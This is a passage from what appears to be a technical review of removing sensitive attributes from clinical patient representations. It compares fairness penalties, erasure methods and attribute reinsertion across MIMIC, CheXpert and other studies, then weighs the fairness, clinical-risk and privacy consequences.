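Adding a fairness penalty to an ordinary network does not compress the patient representation, so any loss in predictive performance comes from the fairness requirement. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested such penalties on 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, including deaths at Stanford and in MIMIC-III. The study kept each network's settings fixed and raised the penalty's weight in ten steps from 0.001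 to 10.

Some penalties required similar predictions across whole groups (demographic parity), while others required them only among patients with the same outcome. With few exceptions, the outcome-based penalties made predictions steadily worse in every group as their weight grew. Demographic parity had more varied effects and occasionally helped. For example, it raised the AUC for predicting 30-day readmission in Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

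Models trained without penalties were well calibrated in most groups. Outcome-based penalties generally made calibration worse, while demographic parity often changed it little. When the attribute was age and the outcome was death in hospital, calibration relative to other groups worsened for only a few age groups, so an average over all patients could miss the change. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah caution that adding a penalty to the loss may exaggerate the tradeoff compared with methods that treat fairness as a constraint.

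In later work on heart disease, they similarly found that building fairness into the training of models used to prescribe statins typically gave patients no greater net benefit, according to the summary in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Mortality models perform differently across groups even without a fairness penalty, so a study needs a separate baseline for each group. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an unpenalised model predicting 30-day mortality on MIMIC-IV had an AUC of 0.955 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.853 for those aged 80 or older.

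A model can also have a good AUC and still miss most of the patients who die. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) compared several fairness methods on MIMIC-IV, with 494 deaths among 4,400 test stays. Reweighting, which changes how much each patient counts in training, scored well on AUC and accuracy. But at the usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged only about 15 to 45 percent of the patients who died, depending on ethnic group, compared with 70 to 96 percent for the ordinary model and the other methods. Its accuracy was high partly because 89 percent of the patients survived. Leaving the sensitive attributes out of the input had a much smaller effect.

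### Outcomes nobody foresaw

Most studies test a representation only on the outcome used to train it, although the people who receive it will want to predict other outcomes. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer could get the same score on such a test by replacing the whole representation with the model's yes-or-no prediction.

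They built a broader test from the Heritage Health records, with age above or below 60 as the sensitive attribute. The training outcome was whether a patient's Charlson index, a score for serious chronic illness, was above zero. They then used the trained representations to predict four groups of conditions not used in training. The table describes the outcomes before any removal, using a classifier trained on the original records.

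| Outcome | Agreement with the training outcome | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner answer | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlson index (training outcome) | 100% | 75.1% | 68.0% | 0.358 |
| METAB3 (metabolic) | 70.3% | 78.4% | 65.1% | 0.394 |
| NEUMENT (neurological) | 63.3% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.242 |
| ARTHSPIN (joints) | 61.9% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 0.174 |
| MSC2a3 (miscellaneous) | 50.0% | 78.4% | 61.9% | 0.201 |

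Agreement is the share of patients with the same label for both outcomes, and 50 percent means the outcomes are roughly unrelated. The gap is the demographic parity distance.

Pouget and colleagues tested five methods for learning fair representations, including the fair normalizing flows that did well on X-rays. All five worked reasonably well for metabolic conditions, which agree most with the training outcome, and clearly worse for conditions weakly related to it. For some of the weakly related conditions, predictors trained on these representations had larger gaps between age groups than the classifier trained without regard to fairness.

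This can happen when the representation drops the details that identify a particular condition and keeps a general signal of poor health. A predictor for joint disease then has little to use except that signal, which is closely related to age. With the original records, it could have relied on signs of joint disease in patients of any age.

When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each outcome, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on all of them, so the unrelated outcomes were not inherently too hard. FARE uses a decision tree to sort patients into groups and gives everyone in a group the same representation. When trained to preserve the record rather than to predict the Charlson index, it did much better on weakly related outcomes and worse on closely related ones. The same change helped two other methods only slightly and was not enough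 for the miscellaneous conditions.

The same problem could affect STEER's z, which training builds around a single forecast.

### Separating the attribute and putting it back

Some of the loss in predictive performance from removing a sensitive attribute is avoidable when the person making the prediction is allowed to know the attribute. A model can remove the attribute from the representation, where it may be mixed with other signals, and then use it as a separate input.

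*Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2022) does this for hospital records. Its model, PriMeD, looks for confounders, unrecorded factors such as poverty or living habits that affect both a patient's measurements and the outcome. The deconfounder method infers substitutes for these factors from how the recorded variables depend on one another.

PriMeD first trains a variational autoencoder that, like the Variational Fair Autoencoder, receives the sensitive attributes in both the encoder and the decoder. Training gives more weight to patients with rarer attributes. A second network then predicts the outcome from the latents, the clinical record and the attributes, using the latents to weight each recorded variable.

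On MIMIC-III, with insurance, ethnicity and gender as the sensitive attributes, PriMeD predicted death with an AUC of 0.7013, compared with 0.6984 for an ordinary network and 0.6553 to 0.6944 for five other fairness methods. The difference in AUC between White and non-White patients fell from 0.018 to 0.015. PriMeD's gain of 0.003 over the ordinary network is too small to mean much without confidence intervals, but it didn't lower the AUC as the other methods did.

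For knee replacement patients, Liu, Li and Yu obtained an AUC of 0.641 for a repeat operation and 0.590 for readmission when they predicted from the latents alone. The second network without the latents reached 0.675 and 0.637, and the complete model reached 0.682 and 0.641. The latents alone scored 0.034 and 0.047 below the second network. This loss combines the effects of compression and of conditioning on the attributes, and it matters for any hospital that plans to share only the latents.

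*FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) applies the same idea to chest X-rays. It first trains a network to predict sex, age and race from the image, then trains a diagnostic encoder with penalties that discourage its representation from overlapping with the first network's. Finally, a small network converts the patient's recorded attributes into scaling factors and applies them to the diagnostic representation. An adversary keeps the encoder from relearning the attributes during this last stage, and each group gets its own cutoff for a positive diagnosis.

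The test covered four diseases on CheXpert. The table gives averages, and every method used the same rule for choosing cutoffs. FCRO is an earlier method that uses the overlap penalties but does not put the attributes back.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 0.744 | 0.168 |
| FCRO (attribute separated) | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.162 |
| FairREAD (attribute separated and put back) | 0.839 | 0.736 | 0.129 |

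Separating the attributes lowered the AUC by 0.031, and FairREAD more than recovered the loss. Some of the recovery may come from FairREAD's extra layers rather than from the attributes. An ordinary network that receives age, sex and race as inputs would be the right comparison, but Gao and colleagues did not include one. Their closest baseline is FairAdaBN, which uses separate normalisation settings for each group and reached an AUC of 0.826.

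The data also favoured putting the attributes back, because Gao and colleagues had removed images to widen the differences in disease rates between groups, to about 16 percentage points for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs. This made the attributes more useful for diagnosis than they would be in the full data set. When the team tested the models on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess, FairREAD's advantage in AUC over ordinary training shrank from 0.027 to 0.003 for an enlarged heart, and from 0.013 to 0.007 for fluid around the lungs.

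### Cost and leakage side by side

A small loss in performance is a good result only if the attribute is gone, because a method that removes nothing also leaves performance unchanged. When Liu and colleagues trained their summarizer to hide recorded gender, the summaries stayed about as good as before. Gender became harder to predict from the model's state at the last word, though still easier than chance, and the averaged version of the same representation still revealed it almost completely.

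The fairest reports measure how well the same representation predicts both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for census data with linear probes. The AUC for the attribute fell from 0.746 to 0.542 after adversarial training. Nonlinear probes would have made the evidence stronger.

Clinical studies often do not report leakage figures. FairREAD's evidence that the attributes were removed is a two-dimensional map of the representation in which the demographic groups do not form separate clusters. A probe could still find differences that are lost in two dimensions.

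In the table below, the unmarked figures are AUCs. In X-ray studies that measured both attribute removal and diagnostic performance, the methods that reduced diagnostic performance least mostly left the attribute in place, and the method that reduced sex prediction to chance lost 0.08 to 0.09 in diagnostic AUC. Normalizing flows came closest to avoiding this trade-off.

| Study and method | Data and task | Leakage before | Leakage after | Utility before | Utility after |
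|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and Voldman, split autoencoder | MIMIC-IV sepsis, SOFA score | Sex: 0.823–0.831 | No probe on z in the main article | Error 1.69 | Error 1.75 |
| Patlatzoglou and colleagues, compression only | ECGs, death within five years | Sex: 0.93 | Sex: 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Pfohl and colleagues, 2019, pairing penalty for race | Stanford, death in hospital | Not measured | Not measured | 0.893 | 0.859 without the penalty, 0.800 at weight 1 |
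| Liu and colleagues, deconfounder | MIMIC-III, death | Not measured | Not measured | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Gao and colleagues, attribute put back | CheXpert, four diseases | Not measured | Map only | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| Sun and colleagues, two heads | CheXpert, four tasks | Sex: 86.2% accuracy | Sex: 82.5% accuracy | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Parikh and colleagues, adversary | CheXpert, edema | Sex: 0.961 | Sex: 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
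| Parikh and colleagues, normalizing flows | CheXpert, edema, with half of the women's positive images removed | Sex: 0.978 | Sex: 0.623 | 0.839 | 0.830 |
| Parikh and colleagues, Obliviator | CheXpert, edema | Sex: 0.961 | Sex: 0.500–0.514 | 0.840 | 0.749–0.759 |
| He and colleagues, LEACE | Dunedin X-rays, collapsed lung | Chest tube, within diagnosis groups: 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.907 (linear) | 0.731 (linear) |

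## What removal does for fairness and privacy

A hospital that removes a sensitive attribute from its patient representations usually loses some accuracy, and in return expects fairer predictions and better privacy protection for its patients. Removal improves fairness only if the representation encodes the attribute, the prediction uses it, and that use makes errors more common in one group.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

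Yeonsu Kim and colleagues, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), directly tested whether predictions use the patient attributes that a representation encodes. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess through six large pretrained image models with frozen weights. From the representations, they trained linear probes to predict 24 patient attributes and linear predictors for ten findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For each attribute, they then subtracted the part of the representation that a linear regression on that attribute could explain, retrained the predictors and measured how far the diagnostic AUC fell.

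| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the three attributes to predict and mattered least to the diagnoses. The loss from removing an attribute was mostly larger when the attribute and the finding were more closely related among the patients. The odds ratio between the two explained about half of the variation in loss across 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, and how strongly the attribute was encoded explained almost nothing more. The loss from removing age was 0.012, because an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs are more common in older people and visible on the image.

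Removing race barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead, the gap widened to 0.079. Some of the gap is probably noise, because comparing the highest and lowest of four AUCs exaggerates chance variation in small groups. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUCs were between 0.752 and 0.767.

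The test covers only linear use. After the subtraction, a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a nonlinear predictor could have used either. Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear form of removal, and sex and race still mattered least. They did not establish what happens when developers retrain the image model on the clinical task, as is common.

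A split representation can also be used to test whether a clinical model relies on a sensitive attribute. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, trained a model that separates an attribute from the rest of an X-ray and then generates the image again with the attribute changed. A statistical test checks whether the diagnosis changes too. On synthetic data, the test flagged 96.1 percent of biased models but also 22.0 percent of fair ones. A hospital with a split autoencoder could do something similar by overwriting b, decoding the record and giving the altered record to its clinical model. If z still held the patient's sex, however, overwriting b would only partly change the record, and the test could miss a biased model.

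### Why removal rarely improves predictions

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked whether removing an attribute can ever make predictions more accurate. They divide the record x into features that the disease causes, written here as x_y, and features that the attribute causes, x_a. In a photograph of a skin lesion, x_y is the lesion and x_a is the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a data set unbiased if x_a adds nothing to a prediction from x_y:

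p(y | x_y, x_a) = p(y | x_y)

Removal is effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute and the new training does not. It is harmless if the new representation holds as much information about y as the full record, for the patients the hospital will use the model on.

The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps exactly the features that help predict y. It therefore encodes x_a only if x_a helps predict y among the training patients, so removal can be effective only when the training data are biased. A representation without the attribute can depend only on x_y, so removal is harmless only if x_a does not help predict y among the test patients. When both sets of patients come from the same distribution, x_a helps in both or in neither, so removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

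Networks trained in the ordinary way keep much information that they do not need, as the SOFA models of Liao and Voldman did with sex. In the experiment by Parikh and colleagues with normalizing flows, matching men's and women's representations within each diagnosis group lowered the AUC for sex from 0.98 to 0.60, while the AUC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Much of the sex information was therefore unnecessary for predicting edema. But removing information that does not affect a prediction does little for fairness, because that information was not making the prediction unfair. For patients like those in the training data, removal could improve accuracy only by reducing overfitting.

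Jones and colleagues tested the argument in 660 training runs on five data sets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. They compared ordinary training with training against an adversary. When training and test patients came from the same distribution, the adversary left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in both patient groups, for all eleven combinations of data set and attribute.

They then biased the training data against one group by corrupting its images so that disease looked different, dropping some of its samples so that the disease rate changed, or corrupting its labels. They tested on unbiased data. The adversary improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when its images had been corrupted and the attribute was easy to predict from them. When the attribute was hard to predict, the adversary lowered accuracy substantially in both groups, probably because a faint attribute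 signal overlaps with the signs of disease, so removing it damages them too.

These experiments test a common training method more than complete removal, since sex remained almost fully predictable after adversarial training in the X-ray tests by Parikh and colleagues. They also depend on bias that the researchers introduced and could therefore leave out. A hospital seldom knows which biases its records contain, and if it had an unbiased data set, it could train on that instead.

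### Evidence that encoding matters

Other studies link encoding to unfair predictions. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Beth Israel Deaconess, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and the settings. The better a linear probe could predict the attribute from a model, the more the model's rate of missed disease tended to differ between groups. The correlation across models was 0.82 for age in models that label an X-ray as free of findings, and 0.59 for sex in models that predict a collapsed lung.

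Gaps in missed disease were up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial training and a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group closed much of the gap at the same hospital with little loss of AUC. But models with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere, and for five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial training did best. These results are the strongest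 evidence in favour of removal, and they concern a change of hospital, a kind of shift for which the proof by Jones and colleagues does not rule out a benefit.

The correlation across models does not show that encoding causes the gaps. A model that relies heavily on age will encode age strongly and treat age groups differently, so it will look like a model whose encoding caused the gaps. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode an attribute without using it. The same caution applies to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which reports that a leading X-ray model encodes race far better than radiologists can judge it, and also misses disease more often in female, younger and Black patients. An intervention gives better evidence. In *Drop the shortcuts*, altering the training images made race harder to detect and predictions fairer,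 although altered images may also improve a model in other ways.

### Erasure and missed disease

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), Sahar Askari and Amin Golnari used pretrained networks to compute representations of X-rays from 15,000 CheXpert patients, then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. They trained small neural networks on both the original and the erased representations. Their main measure of unfairness was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images showing disease that the model labels as having no finding. The table shows how much higher this rate was in each group than in the largest group for that attribute.

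| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure cut the gap in missed-diagnosis rates for patients under 40 by two thirds with BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on biomedical images and text, and by a quarter with RAD-DINO. Diagnostic AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The improvement for Black patients was uncertain because its confidence interval included zero. With BiomedCLIP, the missed-diagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 0.027 below the reference group's to 0.035 above it, so erasure partly shifted missed diagnoses from younger patients to the oldest.

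This result is consistent with that of Kim and colleagues, who removed attributes linearly and saw no change in the gaps, because the two studies measured different things. If every score in a group moves by the same amount, the AUC within the group stays the same, but the underdiagnosis rate changes because it depends on a cutoff. Young patients have less disease on average, so a model that can infer age probably gives them lower scores, which would push some sick young patients below the cutoff. Linear erasure reduces that shift. A hospital could also compensate for it by choosing a separate cutoff for each age group, if it is willing to use age at prediction time.

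The evidence for a fairness benefit is still limited. Askari and Golnari estimated the changes from three training runs. They also fitted LEACE on all patients, including the test patients, because they were studying the effect of erasure, not proposing it for clinical use. In a second X-ray collection, the gaps before erasure were small and followed a different pattern, so the benefit may not carry over.

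Removal can also make predictions fairer by one measure and less fair by another. The table gives Parikh and colleagues' results for edema after they removed half of the women's positive images. They matched the two sexes' representations either overall or separately among patients with and without edema.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Matched overall | Matched within diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|
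| Diagnostic AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration bias | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last row compares how far the average predicted risk is from the true rate in each sex. After overall matching, this error differed by 10 percentage points between the sexes, enough to change who gets treated if doctors act on the predicted risk. On a Dutch tabular dataset, where attribute and outcome were also related, overall matching raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71.

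Parikh and colleagues also proved that matching within diagnosis groups still holds when the disease becomes more or less common in each demographic group, provided the disease looks the same, while overall matching does not. A z that is independent of sex in Boston can therefore reveal sex at a hospital where men and women have different disease rates, even if the encoder is unchanged.

### Attributes that carry clinical information

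Removal assumes that the prediction should not depend on the attribute, but some attributes help doctors estimate risk. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) refitted a clinical model without race and ethnicity to measure the effect, using about 3.3 million mammograms from 931,186 women. The model estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer over six years, and doctors use it to decide how often to screen her and whether to add other scans.

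| Women screened every year | With race and ethnicity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all women | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Predicted divided by observed cancers, Black women | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Predicted divided by observed cancers, Asian women | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer whom the model had flagged | 6.1% | 16.7% |

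Removing race hardly changed the AUC, so a hospital that judged the removal by AUC would have thought its effect negligible. Yet the model without race underestimated risk in Black women by 39 percent and flagged fewer than half of those who developed advanced cancer. With race included, ratios of predicted to observed risk of exactly 1.00 are expected, because a logistic regression with a term for each group matches that group's average on the data used to fit it. The fall to 0.61 is still informative, because it shows that the other variables did not make up for the missing term.

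Removing race and ethnicity from the model also had a benefit: the share of all Black women it flagged fell from 58.5 to 24.1 percent, so fewer women who would never develop advanced cancer would face extra scans and biopsies. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour keeping race and ethnicity in the model, because Black women develop advanced cancer at about twice the rate of White women. They deleted only that variable, and the remaining variables still carried traces of it. A split or an erasure that also removed those traces could lower the estimates for Black women further.

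A sensitive attribute can also indicate how reliable another measurement is. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of colorectal cancer raised the odds of the disease by 74 percent among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because their family histories were less completely recorded. A model without race treated a blank family history as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half with higher predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Pulse oximeters raise a similar problem in intensive care, because a model cannot correct a reading for skin colour without information about it.

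One reply is that race stands in for causes that a hospital could measure instead. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reviews models whose developers replaced race with such measurements. A calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean had lowered its estimate by 15 to 18 percent for Black and Hispanic women. Its 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed as well as the original. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease replaced race with biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation, and predicted about as well as the earlier model.

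Replacing race in a risk model requires good substitutes. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* argues that postal-area deprivation scores describe the area, not the patient. In its cohort, 35.9 percent of Black patients and 20.7 percent of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, and the model would underestimate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points if race were dropped. That estimate is based only on the size of the race term, so refitting the model on the other variables might reduce the error.

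Another reply is that the outcome itself may reflect unequal treatment. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models on 376,211 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV to predict hospital admission. Adding race left accuracy at 0.768 and moved the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839. But it lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. The outcome is a past decision by hospital staff, who admitted 43.4 percent of White patients and 28.6 percent of Black patients. If some of that difference reflects unequal treatment, a model given race will reproduce it.

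Zink and colleagues make the same exception for biased outcomes. The case for including an attribute in a model is stronger when the outcome is a disease or a death than when it is someone's decision, such as an admission or a referral. This favours keeping b as a separate block over erasing the attribute permanently, because a user can then include b when forecasting cancer and leave it out when forecasting admission.

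### Three privacy risks

Privacy is a stronger reason than fairness to separate sensitive attributes from clinical information, because it applies even if the clinical model never used the attributes. But "privacy" covers at least three different risks.

| Risk | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | What a split can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The shared z | The patient's sex, age or race | Reduce it, as far as z passes the leakage test |
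| Re-identification | z and other information about named people | Whose record it is | Remove a few clues |
| Membership inference | A person's record and access to a trained model | Whether the model was trained on that record | Nothing, on the present evidence |

The split is designed to prevent attribute inference, but a z that predicts the outcome still reveals whatever the outcome reveals about the attribute.

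By a rough count, removing sensitive attributes does little to prevent re-identification. Knowing that a patient is a man over 67 narrows the search to about a quarter of the 65,366 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Knowing that he is also Black shrinks the pool by perhaps another factor of ten, which still leaves more than a thousand people. To single out one of them, an attacker needs clinical detail, such as an unusual combination of diagnoses or laboratory values, which z is built to keep. An attacker who had the encoder and part of someone's record could also compute an approximate z and look for the closest match.

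In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's record submits it to the trained model and judges from the model's confidence whether the record was in the training data. This can work because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that this matters when belonging to the training group reveals something about a patient. If every patient in the training data had cancer, for example, membership reveals a cancer diagnosis.

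To measure the risk for individuals, the researchers trained 200 models on random halves of each data set and compared each record's scores from models trained on it with its scores from the other models. Averaged over all records, the attack was little better than guessing whether a record had been used in training, but for some patients it was almost perfect. Among emergency records from MIMIC-IV, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Black patients appeared 31 percent more often among the most exposed records than in the data as a whole, and patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126 percent more often.

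Askari and Golnari ran the same kind of audit on their X-ray models and found no evidence that hiding race would protect the groups most at risk. For each patient, they compared how clearly the representation revealed sex, race or age with how easily an attacker could detect that patient's membership. In all 72 CheXpert comparisons, the association was small enough to treat as zero. Erasure did not help either. With RAD-DINO and a neural network trained for 30 rounds, the attack's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after.

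A nonlinear probe still predicted sex from the erased RAD-DINO representations with an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before erasure, so the experiment cannot show what full removal would do. The comparison between patients, which does not depend on erasure, also suggests no effect. This is to be expected, because half the patients share the same sex, so encoding it does little to make one record memorable. The most exposed patients had many findings, rare findings or representations unlike anyone else's.

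The size of the model and the length of training mattered much more. On RAD-DINO representations, the attacker's AUC was 0.694 with a linear predictor and 0.907 with a neural network trained for 30 rounds, although the two predictors had almost the same diagnostic accuracy. Stopping the neural network after five rounds lowered the attacker's AUC to 0.694. Knolle and colleagues also found that larger models exposed more patients. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients whom an attacker could almost perfectly identify as members rose from zero with their smallest model to one in ten with a large pretrained model.

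These audits covered diagnostic classifiers, and an autoencoder may behave differently. A hospital that publishes its encoder should still assume that outsiders could infer whose records were used to train it, and should protect the training process. Differential privacy does this by adding noise during training, so that the model depends very little on any one record. In tests by Knolle and colleagues, stronger settings lowered the risk to patients, but even under the strictest setting some patients exceeded the guarantee's implied limit. The guarantee covered single records, and these patients had contributed several, so a hospital would have to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's stays together.
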